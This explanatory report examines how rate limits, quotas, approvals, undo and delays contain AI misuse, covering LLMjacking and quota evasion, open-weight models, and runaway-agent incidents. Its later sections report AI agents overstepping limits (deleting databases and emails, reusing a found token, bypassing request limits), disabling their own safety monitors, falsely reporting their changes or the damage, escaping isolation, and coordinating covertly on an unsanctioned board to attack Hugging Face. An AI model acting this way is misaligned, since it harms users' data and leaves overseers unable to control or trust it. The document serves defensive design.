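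According to Help Net Security, the theft of nearly $1 million in under eight hours supplied a reseller that charged about $60 a month for an unlimited plan, while a similar legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. The victim lost about as much as 16,000 of the reseller's customers would pay in a month, and Google believes the reseller can make a profit only with stolen keys. The 500,000 calls averaged a little over 1,000 a minute, about a quarter of Anthropic's lowest published limit for Claude Opus 5.5, so the intruder would not have needed to evade a limit that high.

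Other intruders did try to get around limits. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google's account of a group that tried to create extra API keys and switch on AI services in victims' cloud projects, and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges. Another intruder signed victims up to pay-as-you-go agreements for expensive models, then kept creating and deleting service accounts (cloud identities for programs instead of people) to get around rate limits. The intruder also watched the victims' billing pages to track the cost.

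Replacing accounts helps an intruder only if the limiter counts each one separately. Suppose each service account has a token bucket of b permits that refills at r per second, and the intruder replaces the account every τ seconds. Each account can send up to b + rτ requests in its lifetime, so the average rate can reach

r + b/τ.

With b = 60 and r = 1, opening a new account every minute doubles the rate from 60 requests a minute to 120, and opening one every ten seconds raises it to 420. If the limiter counted requests for the whole project, new accounts would not raise the rate.

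Some intruders gain control of a company's AI settings. Help Net Security describes one who turned ordinary access keys into administrator keys by exploiting a flaw in a gateway, the software that routes a company's requests to AI models. Companies often set their employees' limits there, so an administrator key may be enough to remove those limits. In several other incidents, intruders turned on the victim's AI services, which had been off. A company has little reason to set a spend cap on a service it doesn't use.

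In the clearest case of an intruder trying to raise a limit, described in Google's September 2026 report, the intruder requested more graphics processors in a victim company's name. Channel Insider's *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* dates the intrusion to April. The intruder got in with a leaked access token and created a service account with editor rights. The request was meant to keep unauthorized AI work running, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*. ITmedia reports that the intruder ran several large computers at the victim's expense, but not whether Google granted the extra quota. A quota system that checks only credentials could not distinguish such a request from a legitimate one.

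### Keeping the limit out of reach

In these cases, the access the intruders stole also gave them some control over the limit. An identity subject to a limit should not be able to raise it or create new identities with their own limits, because anyone using that identity could then get around the limit.

A program that only asks a model questions should therefore have a key that permits nothing else. The limit should cover the whole project or organization, and changing it should require a separate credential that the program never holds. A cloud company could also delay every increase by a day and notify the customer immediately, while letting reductions take effect at once. According to TechRadar, Google advises giving each account only the permissions it needs and treating any unauthorized activation of an AI service as a critical security event.

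Automatic limit increases need the same care. On Google's pay-as-you-go service, for example, the limit grows with recent spending, so an intruder's charges might raise the victim's limit without anyone requesting it.

Separating these powers can be inconvenient because some of the software that companies use to set up and remove cloud resources needs to create service accounts. That software can safely keep this power if every account it creates draws on one shared quota. But an intruder who uses up the shared quota also locks out the company's own staff, a danger Sysdig raised in 2024.

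In CrowdStrike's case of nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, a rate limit held after another control failed. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* reports that in May 2026 a cloud service initially refused an intruder access to its AI models. The intruder obtained temporary credentials, raised the stolen identity's permissions and completed the access requirements in the administrative console. Requests then went through until throttling held back the rest. The intruder could use the stolen identity to change its permissions but apparently not the throttle, which took effect too late to prevent the first burst.

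Even a limit that intruders can't change mainly catches heavy use. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Sysdig's Crystal Morin says a company might notice a thief who uses 2 billion text tokens a day but might miss one who uses much less.

An operator can test for this weakness by using its own application's key to try to raise the spend cap, create a service account and switch on an unused service. All three attempts should fail.

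### Endpoints with no limiter

Some AI systems are open to anyone who finds them. Techzine reports that between December 2025 and January 2026, decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions against exposed AI endpoints, an average of 972 a day. Researchers at Pillar Security, who discovered the campaign, found that attackers were looking for model servers with no login and company chatbots with no login or rate limit. Attacks began within hours of an endpoint appearing in internet scan results. A marketplace connected to the campaign resold access to more than 30 AI providers at discounts of 40% to 60%.

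The 35,000 sessions were attempts on decoys, so they are better evidence of how actively attackers search for exposed endpoints than of how much access they stole. By the end of January, 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign against servers that connect models to files, databases and other tools. A rate limit would be a poor defense for those servers because a single command could do damage.

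Adding a limiter to an open endpoint may not help much unless the owner also adds a login. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a decoy belonging to the security company Symantec received over 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of network addresses in 2026. The average was at most about six requests per address, so a limit on each address would probably have refused few requests. The owner could cap the total requests from all callers, which would keep the bill down, but strangers could then use up the whole allowance.

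If the endpoint leads to a company's paid account with an AI provider, the provider's limiter still counts the requests, but under the company's name. If it leads to a model on the company's own server, there may be no other limiter. Symantec's decoy captured the instructions for an attack agent designed to use such exposed models. The agent was to find new targets, steal data and install cryptocurrency-mining software, taking up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. Markovic notes that using a stranger's endpoint also lets attackers avoid the bans that a provider would impose on their own accounts.

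### One model, several clouds

Developers often sell the same model through several companies. For example, customers can get Claude from Anthropic or through Amazon's or Google's cloud. The intruders in Sysdig's 2024 case had software to check stolen keys for all three.

Each seller counts only the requests it handles. If three sellers each allow a customer Q requests a month, a seller that counts x requests knows only that the total lies between x and x + 2Q. A customer who sends it no requests could still have sent 2Q to the other two. If one seller bans the customer, the customer can still use the other two.

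The thefts that Google and Mandiant investigated involved several clouds and model providers, according to World Journal's *Google威脅情報小組警示*. The US agencies' September advisory on distillation describes companies that switched routes when a provider blocked one. A provider can't treat the use of several clouds as suspicious, because honest companies do it too, often to stay online when one cloud fails. Users can also spread requests within a single cloud. The requests in CrowdStrike's case went to several models in several regions. If a cloud counts each model in each region separately, someone with access to four models in five regions has 20 allowances.

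A developer could cap a customer's total use if every seller reported its counts under a common customer identity. This would work for an honest company that uses the same registered name everywhere, but it would do little against a thief who uses one victim's account at Amazon and another's at Google, because the thief would still count as two customers in the combined records.

### Models on the user's own machines

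The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Users who do this need no account with the developer, and the developer can't see their requests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that monitoring, filters and bans all depend on control over access, which developers lose permanently when they release the weights. When the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers repeated the requests a few times. A provider could limit such retries on its own service, but not when the model runs on someone else's computer.

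The largest open models are too big for most people's machines. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Many users therefore rent access. Almost any cloud company can sell it, as Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* explains, so a customer banned by one company can go to another. A customer can also rent a whole server and install the model there, and the server's owner bills for machine time without counting requests.

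Intruders may not pay for the hardware. Google suspects a China-linked espionage group of installing an open-weight model in cloud systems it had already breached, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*.

Discussions among criminals suggest that this route is becoming more popular. The security company Bitsight studied thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. It found that mentions of open-weight models had risen sharply and that skilled criminals were moving to them, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026). Forum members ranked models by how readily they complied with requests, and some removed the models' safety training themselves.

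On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, the attackers combine automated tools originally built to test security with cheap, efficient open models or with model access from illegal resellers. Some of the attacks broke into systems or made services unavailable. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC said the attackers were finding simple weaknesses much faster, including some that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years, rather than exploiting new kinds of vulnerability.

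Neither account gives the number of attackers who used open models or the number who used resellers. This matters because a provider might detect and ban a reseller's accounts, but it has no control over an open model.

### How far open models lag

AISI measured the gap between open and closed models in July 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a harder test, a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it is based on fewer tests. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

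More general comparisons give similar figures. Mozilla, which promotes open models, estimated the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete. According to Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the engineer Sebastian Raschka compared the release date of each major open model with the date a closed model first matched its score on a fixed index.

| Source of the estimate | What it measures | Lag of open models |
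|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | Almost 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, at each open model's release | Usually 2 to 6 months |

The lag is smallest when an open model is released and grows until the next one appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after a closed model first reached its score of 337. By December 3 it was still the best open model, but the lag had grown to 93 days, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

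An average lag can also hide a larger lag in a particular skill. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that its July results don't predict whether open models will match those jumps.

### Do open models make provider limits pointless?

Open models arguably let traffic go round the limiter. If a person can run a free model that is good enough for a harmful project, a limit on Claude or GPT only leads them to switch models, and the chance g that the project's traffic bypasses the provider's limiter is close to 1. Lawfare describes open models as already "extremely useful in orchestrating various offensive cybersecurity tasks", and simple attacks of the kind the NCSC describes probably don't require the best closed models.

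Supporters of limits can reply that open models can't yet do everything closed ones can. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation in which the open model Kimi 2.5 competed well with closed models on structured hacking tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Limits on closed models can still restrict access to such abilities until open models catch up. AISI describes this period as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

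A simple model shows what that time is worth. Suppose defenders need D months to prepare for a new capability after it first appears in a closed model, and an open model matches it after ℓ months. Suppose also that the provider's safeguards, including its limits, prevent a fraction f of the misuse until then and none afterwards. If misuse would otherwise continue at a constant rate, defenders face the equivalent of

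D − f × min(ℓ, D)

months of unrestricted misuse. With D = 6, ℓ = 4 and f = 0.5, the safeguards reduce this from six months to four. If the lag falls to two months, they reduce it only to five. The benefit shrinks with the lag but doesn't reach zero until the lag does.

Criminals' behavior suggests that open models don't serve them as well as closed ones. They still steal access to closed models and pay resellers for it, although open models are free to download. Jailbreaking was the most discussed topic on the forums Bitsight studied, and discussion of it grew by about three quarters during the study. Habit or the cost of hardware to run open models may explain some of this demand.

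However, open models probably substitute best where rate limits work best. Spam and mass scanning for simple weaknesses need many cheap answers more than very good ones. AISI estimated that one run of its simulated network attack, using 100 million text tokens, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek got less far in the attack.

The capabilities that only closed models have may need far fewer requests, and ordinary limits easily allow that many. Under Anthropic's lowest published limits for Claude Opus 5.5, a customer could process 100 million text tokens in about 42 minutes. The lowest monthly spend cap, $500, would allow five runs at $85 each. A provider that wanted its limits to protect such a capability would have to set much lower ones for it or offer it only to vetted customers.

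## Do limits on actions hold back a runaway agent?

A limit on actions has a better chance of stopping a program that has gone wrong than a person who wants to misuse a model, because the person can look for a route with no limiter on it, while the program usually repeats its mistake. The limit must still count the repeated actions and be able to halt the program. On August 1, 2012, trading software at the American stockbroker Knight Capital ran out of control for 45 minutes. Knight had a count and a limit that might have stopped the software, but neither did.

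### A trading program that lost count

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs the failure. Knight's software split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to the exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares it had traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the company moved the counting function to an earlier point in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

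In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the switch that had once started Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. On August 1 the other seven handled their orders correctly, while the eighth started Power Peg, which no longer had a working count and kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were filled but didn't pass this on to the software sending the orders. From 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. It lost more than $460 million.

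Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. If these positions grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million in about one second. If the loss was proportional to their size, a limit that halted trading at $2 million would have kept the loss to roughly $140,000. Even a limit that took a minute to act would have kept the loss to about $10 million.

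Power Peg bypassed the share count, and nothing stopped when the account reached its limit. Some of Knight's trading groups also had position limits, but these did not count outstanding orders. Similarly, Khan's sub-agents overspent because their program did not count the cost of calls in progress.

Most of Knight's delay in responding came after somebody had noticed the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as trading began. Their monitoring screen showed the positions but not the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while the software kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software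 from the seven good servers, which made those servers run Power Peg as well.

An ordinary rate limit might not have helped much. The software normally handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so a cap on orders per minute would have had to be high. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking a more useful check, one that compared the orders leaving the software with the orders that had entered it. The customer's order sets the limit for such a check, so if the customer asked for 500 shares, the software should stop at 500, however quickly it gets there.

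Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets, according to an SEC press release (2013). It did not admit or deny the findings. The rule requires brokers to have controls that prevent orders above preset financial thresholds.

### One request, many actions

Knight's 212 customer orders led to almost 19,000 trades each on average, so a limiter that counted customer orders would have registered little activity. A cap on an AI agent's queries can likewise fail to limit its actions, because one query can lead to many of them.

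The software around an agent sends the model a description of the task and the results so far. The model replies with one or more tool calls, which are instructions to do something such as run a command or send an email. The software carries out the calls, adds the results and sends the model another request. One reply may contain several tool calls, and one call may run a script that repeats an action thousands of times. If the agent can make Q requests and each reply leads to at most m actions, the most it can do is

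Qm actions.

A provider's rate limit restricts how many requests an agent can send to the model, but how much each reply can do depends on the agent's tools. If one reply can start a script that deletes 10,000 records, an agent allowed 60 model requests an hour could delete 600,000 records in that hour. To prevent this, the company would need a limiter at the database that counts records.

Sub-agents multiply a quota too. Suppose every agent may start c others, down to d levels below the first, and each new agent gets its own quota of q actions. The total is

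q(1 + c + c² + … + cᵈ) = q(cᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(c − 1).

If each agent has a quota of q = 100 actions and can create c = 5 sub-agents, with d = 3 levels of sub-agents below the first agent, there can be 156 agents. Together they can take 15,600 actions without any agent exceeding its quota. If agents can also replace sub-agents that have finished, the total has no limit. The combined rate limit also grows with each new agent, because each one starts with its own full bucket of permits.

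Dividing one budget among all the agents in the tree prevents this. The first agent receives, say, 100 actions, and must give up part of its budget to start a sub-agent. It might give 20 actions to each of three sub-agents and keep 40, and one of those sub-agents might pass 5 of its 20 to a sub-agent of its own. Starting an agent never adds actions to the budget, so the whole tree can take at most 100, however many agents it contains. A sub-agent returns the actions it doesn't use. If it crashes, the software should treat its share as used until someone can confirm otherwise.

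All the agents could instead draw on a single counter. This wastes less quota, because no sub-agent reserves actions it doesn't need, but one faulty sub-agent can use up the whole allowance. Either arrangement also needs a rule for rates. If the whole tree may take 10 actions a minute, its agents must divide those 10 or share one limiter.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal tests attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, an average of about 58 each.

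If each of the 1,200 agents had its own limit of 10 messages a minute, the group could send 70,000 messages in about six minutes. Sending them would take almost five days if the whole group shared that limit. But a shared limit that covered only approved channels would have counted none of these messages, because the agents sent them on a message board that nobody had planned for them to have.

### What thirty-five seconds allows

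A limit only delays a runaway agent, so its value depends on how quickly somebody can stop the agent. On November 9, 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that it says halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Infostart's *35 másodperc alatt állíthatja le az elszabaduló AI-t az OpenAI új rendszere* (2026) reproduces the announcement.

Each research job receives an ID when it starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks that the job still has permission to continue. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitoring system has Control Room withdraw the permission. The withdrawal can take effect after a delay. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that the system caches permissions to help it handle the volume of requests, so an engine may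 rely on a recently stored permission that Control Room has already withdrawn. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

By the exposure formula, an agent that takes ten actions a second can take about 350 more in those 35 seconds, plus any burst its limiter allows. An agent limited to one action a second can take about 35.

But the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* recounts a September incident in which an agent in training found a way to reach an outside chatbot from its isolated environment. A monitoring model raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. The expected automatic stop didn't happen, staff were unsure whether to end the run, and someone stopped it by hand two and a half hours later. The table applies two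 invented rates of action to these delays.

| Stage | Duration | Actions at 10 a second | Actions at 10 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the monitor's alert | 15 minutes | 9,000 | 150 |
| From the alert to the manual stop | 2.5 hours | 90,000 | 1,500 |
| Longest delay in Control Room | 35 seconds | 350 | 6 |

Knight's losses also grew while people who knew something was wrong tried to decide what to do. This is a good argument for limits on agents, because a rate limit keeps working while people decide. Control Room could have shortened the September incident only if someone, or the monitoring system, had given the order sooner.

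Stopping the model's output may not stop every action, either. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying process may keep running after it loses access to the model. If the model has already started a script that deletes files, the script can finish without another reply. The figure of 350 therefore depends on each action needing new output from the model. To stop actions that don't, the operator would also have to end the process or cut off its access to the files.

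The harm per action also matters. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its frontier models with no live internet access, inside several layers of isolation. If that isolation holds, 350 more actions inside it would probably do much less damage than 350 changes to a hospital's patient records.

Control Room's job ID could also help with sub-agents. One ID covers a job's requests to every model and engine it uses, and when OpenAI stops the job, they all reject its requests. A limiter that counted requests by job ID could make a job's sub-agents share one budget, as long as an agent couldn't get a new budget by registering another job.

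Control Room covers OpenAI's own research. Diario TI reports that OpenAI says it can also take down its public deployments quickly, but gives no times. If an agent is running on a customer's own computer, a person may have to reach the keyboard to stop it.

### Which incidents a limit could have contained

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the agent OpenClaw to her main email inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent had worked well for weeks on a smaller test inbox. In the main one, it deleted more than 200 emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and ran to the computer that hosted it. She later told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on that machine (IBTimes UK, *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini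 Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*).

A rate limit could have saved most of those emails. Yue was already trying to stop the agent, so she needed only a few more minutes. At ten deletions a minute, an agent would need 20 minutes to delete 200 emails, and someone who reached the computer after five minutes would lose about 50.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes another long series of actions. Researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on an old German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. On September 5 OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

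OpenAI could have limited the damage by capping how much its agents wrote to outside websites. The wiki's owner could have limited it too, by allowing only 20 edits a day across the whole site, about as many as honest users make in a decade. At that rate, 17,000 posts would have taken more than two years. A limit on each account or network address might have done less, since many agents can post under different ones.

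The table compares these cases with the PocketOS deletion and the Hugging Face messages. It assumes one limit of ten actions a minute across all the agents involved, with no initial burst.

| Incident | Actions | Shortest time under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | 1 | None |
| Yue's inbox | Over 200 | 20 minutes |
| German wiki | About 17,000 | 28 hours |
| Messages before and during the Hugging Face attack | Over 70,000 | Almost 5 days |

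PocketOS lost its database to that single call on April 24, 2026. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a first-hand account by the company's founder, Crane, describes what led to it. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searched for an API token that would let it do so, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also delete the company's live data. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and PocketOS first had to restore a copy that was three months old.

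Crane complains that Railway's API had neither a rate limit nor a cooldown for destructive operations. Of the two, only a cooldown could have helped, and only if it had delayed the first deletion.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says that every Railway token in effect had full powers. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens were available but that Railway's design steered customers toward broad ones. Either way, a token restricted to web domains would have prevented the deletion without any limit on the number of actions.

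In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was using it to build. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. This incident probably belongs in the same group, since one command can delete a database.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and recovery was impossible. But Lemkin reported, in posts that LatestLY reproduces, that the recovery function did work. According to Fortune (2025), the agent may have made up its answer or not known about the available options. People who respond to a runaway agent therefore shouldn't rely on its description of the damage when deciding what they can still save.

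Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of the test and live databases, better recovery and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. These remedies did not include a rate limit. If the databases had been separate, the same command would have deleted only test data.

### Limits that an agent can forget or remove

Yue's instruction to wait for approval was itself a limit, set at zero deletions until she approved. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records her explanation that the instruction was lost when the agent's software shortened the conversation to fit into the model's working memory. An instruction to delete at most ten emails an hour could have been lost in the same way. A limiter at the email server would have kept counting deletions even after the instruction was lost.

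Developers can reduce this kind of forgetting but can't yet rule it out. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) warned that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember helped them stay within their instructions for longer.

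Some agents have disabled the software that monitored them. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases from OpenAI's internal coding work, which the company disclosed on October 20, 2026. In the first, someone had told an agent not to send messages during a search of the company's chat system, and the agent later took this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. In the second, an agent was moving a program to match an existing example, and it removed the program's connection to a safety monitor because the example didn't have one. It then falsely told the user that it had not removed the connection.

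CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* also reports that OpenAI had seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. In the two cases described in detail, the agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards and decided that routine instructions allowed weakening them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. OpenAI does not yet know whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tend to avoid oversight.

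These agents weakened monitors, but an agent could also weaken a rate limiter that is part of the program it is editing. It might remove the limiter while tidying the code, or raise the threshold because a test keeps failing. Clearer instructions might be enough to stop an overzealous agent, but not one that tends to avoid oversight. A limiter that the agent can't edit works in either case.

An agent may also try to bypass a limit that gets in the way of its task. OpenAI reports that during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent tried to get around request limits while looking for a way into its target. It also reused an access token that another lab's agent had left exposed. The PocketOS agent likewise found a token that nobody had given it. A limiter that counts only requests made with the agent's own key will miss those it makes with a different one.

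The limiter should therefore run outside the agent's workspace, and every route to the protected system should pass through it. As with the precaution against stolen keys, no credential the agent can reach should let it change the limit or open a route around the limiter.

OpenAI placed Control Room's check in the inference engines for a similar reason. Research teams write and change the code for their own jobs, so a check in that code could easily disappear. Far fewer versions of the inference software exist, and every job needs it to get model output. OpenAI also searches continuously for engines started without the check, by accident or on purpose.

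Operators could test a limiter with the kind of routine work that led to OpenAI's October cases. A tester could ask an agent, working on a separate copy of the system, to update a program to match an example that has no limiter. The tester would then send more requests than the limit allows and check whether the system starts refusing them, without counting the agent's own report of its changes as evidence.

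### Approval, undo and delay

The right cap on an irreversible action is often zero unless a person approves an exception. The system that carries out the action has to enforce this approval requirement. Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message. Email would be a poor choice for an agent that manages the user's inbox, because the agent might be able to answer it.

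Approval works best when requests are rare. Yue would have needed 33 minutes to spend ten seconds on each of 200 deletions, and most people would start clicking without reading long before then. Grouping the requests can help. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's dashboard collects proposed changes so that a customer can review them together before any take effect. A customer can fairly easily spot "delete the live database" among four routine changes, but could miss it among 200.

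Developers can also use a monitor to pause an agent only when something looks wrong. OpenAI's system for long-running models reviews the agent's whole series of actions, and it pauses the session and alerts the user if it finds signs that the agent is bypassing a restriction. This interrupts the user less often than requiring approval for every action, but any bypass that the monitor misses goes ahead.

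Undo lets the agent keep working and leaves checking until later. It requires a copy of the data that the agent can't destroy in the same action as the original, which Lemkin had and PocketOS at first seemed not to have. It also works only on systems the operator controls. Knight couldn't cancel its trades by restoring a backup, and a company can't take back a secret that its agent has published.

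Delayed execution gives people time to cancel an action before it becomes final. Railway's software calculates a deletion time and marks the volume as scheduled for deletion, as Abdelwahab describes in a separate post. Delay combines well with a rate limit. Suppose an agent starts making unwanted deletions, someone stops it and cancels the pending ones after time L, and each deletion becomes final only after a delay W. If L is longer than W, at most

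b + r(L − W)

deletions are final by then. If L is shorter than W, none are.

Suppose the limiter allows 50 deletions an hour with no initial burst, and nobody notices the problem for three days. The agent can permanently delete 3,600 records in that time. If each deletion takes effect only after 48 hours, 1,200 are final and people can still cancel the other 2,400. If someone notices within a day, they can cancel all the deletions made so far. The same delay would have protected PocketOS, since Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

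The delay only works if it applies to every route and the agent cannot shorten it. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer asked Railway to recover a deleted volume. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee replied that the 48-hour recovery period did not apply because the deletion had gone through the API.

The table compares the four controls.

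| Control | One destructive action | A long series of small actions | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit or quota | Doesn't prevent it | Reduces the damage until someone responds | Slows honest bulk work |
| Approval | Prevents it if the person understands the request | Produces too many requests to read carefully | Takes up people's attention |
| Undo | Reverses it if a safe copy exists | Works, but separating good changes from bad ones takes time | Can't recall money or information that has left the system |
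| Delayed execution | Allows someone to cancel it | Allows someone to cancel the recent actions | Unsuitable for urgent work |

An operator can combine rate limits, recovery periods and human approval according to how easily people can reverse each kind of action. An email agent might be allowed to archive messages freely, while the server limits it to 50 deletions an hour and keeps deleted messages for 30 days. Emptying the bin early would require approval on the user's phone. If the agent went wrong overnight, the user might wake after eight hours to find 400 messages in the bin, all recoverable.
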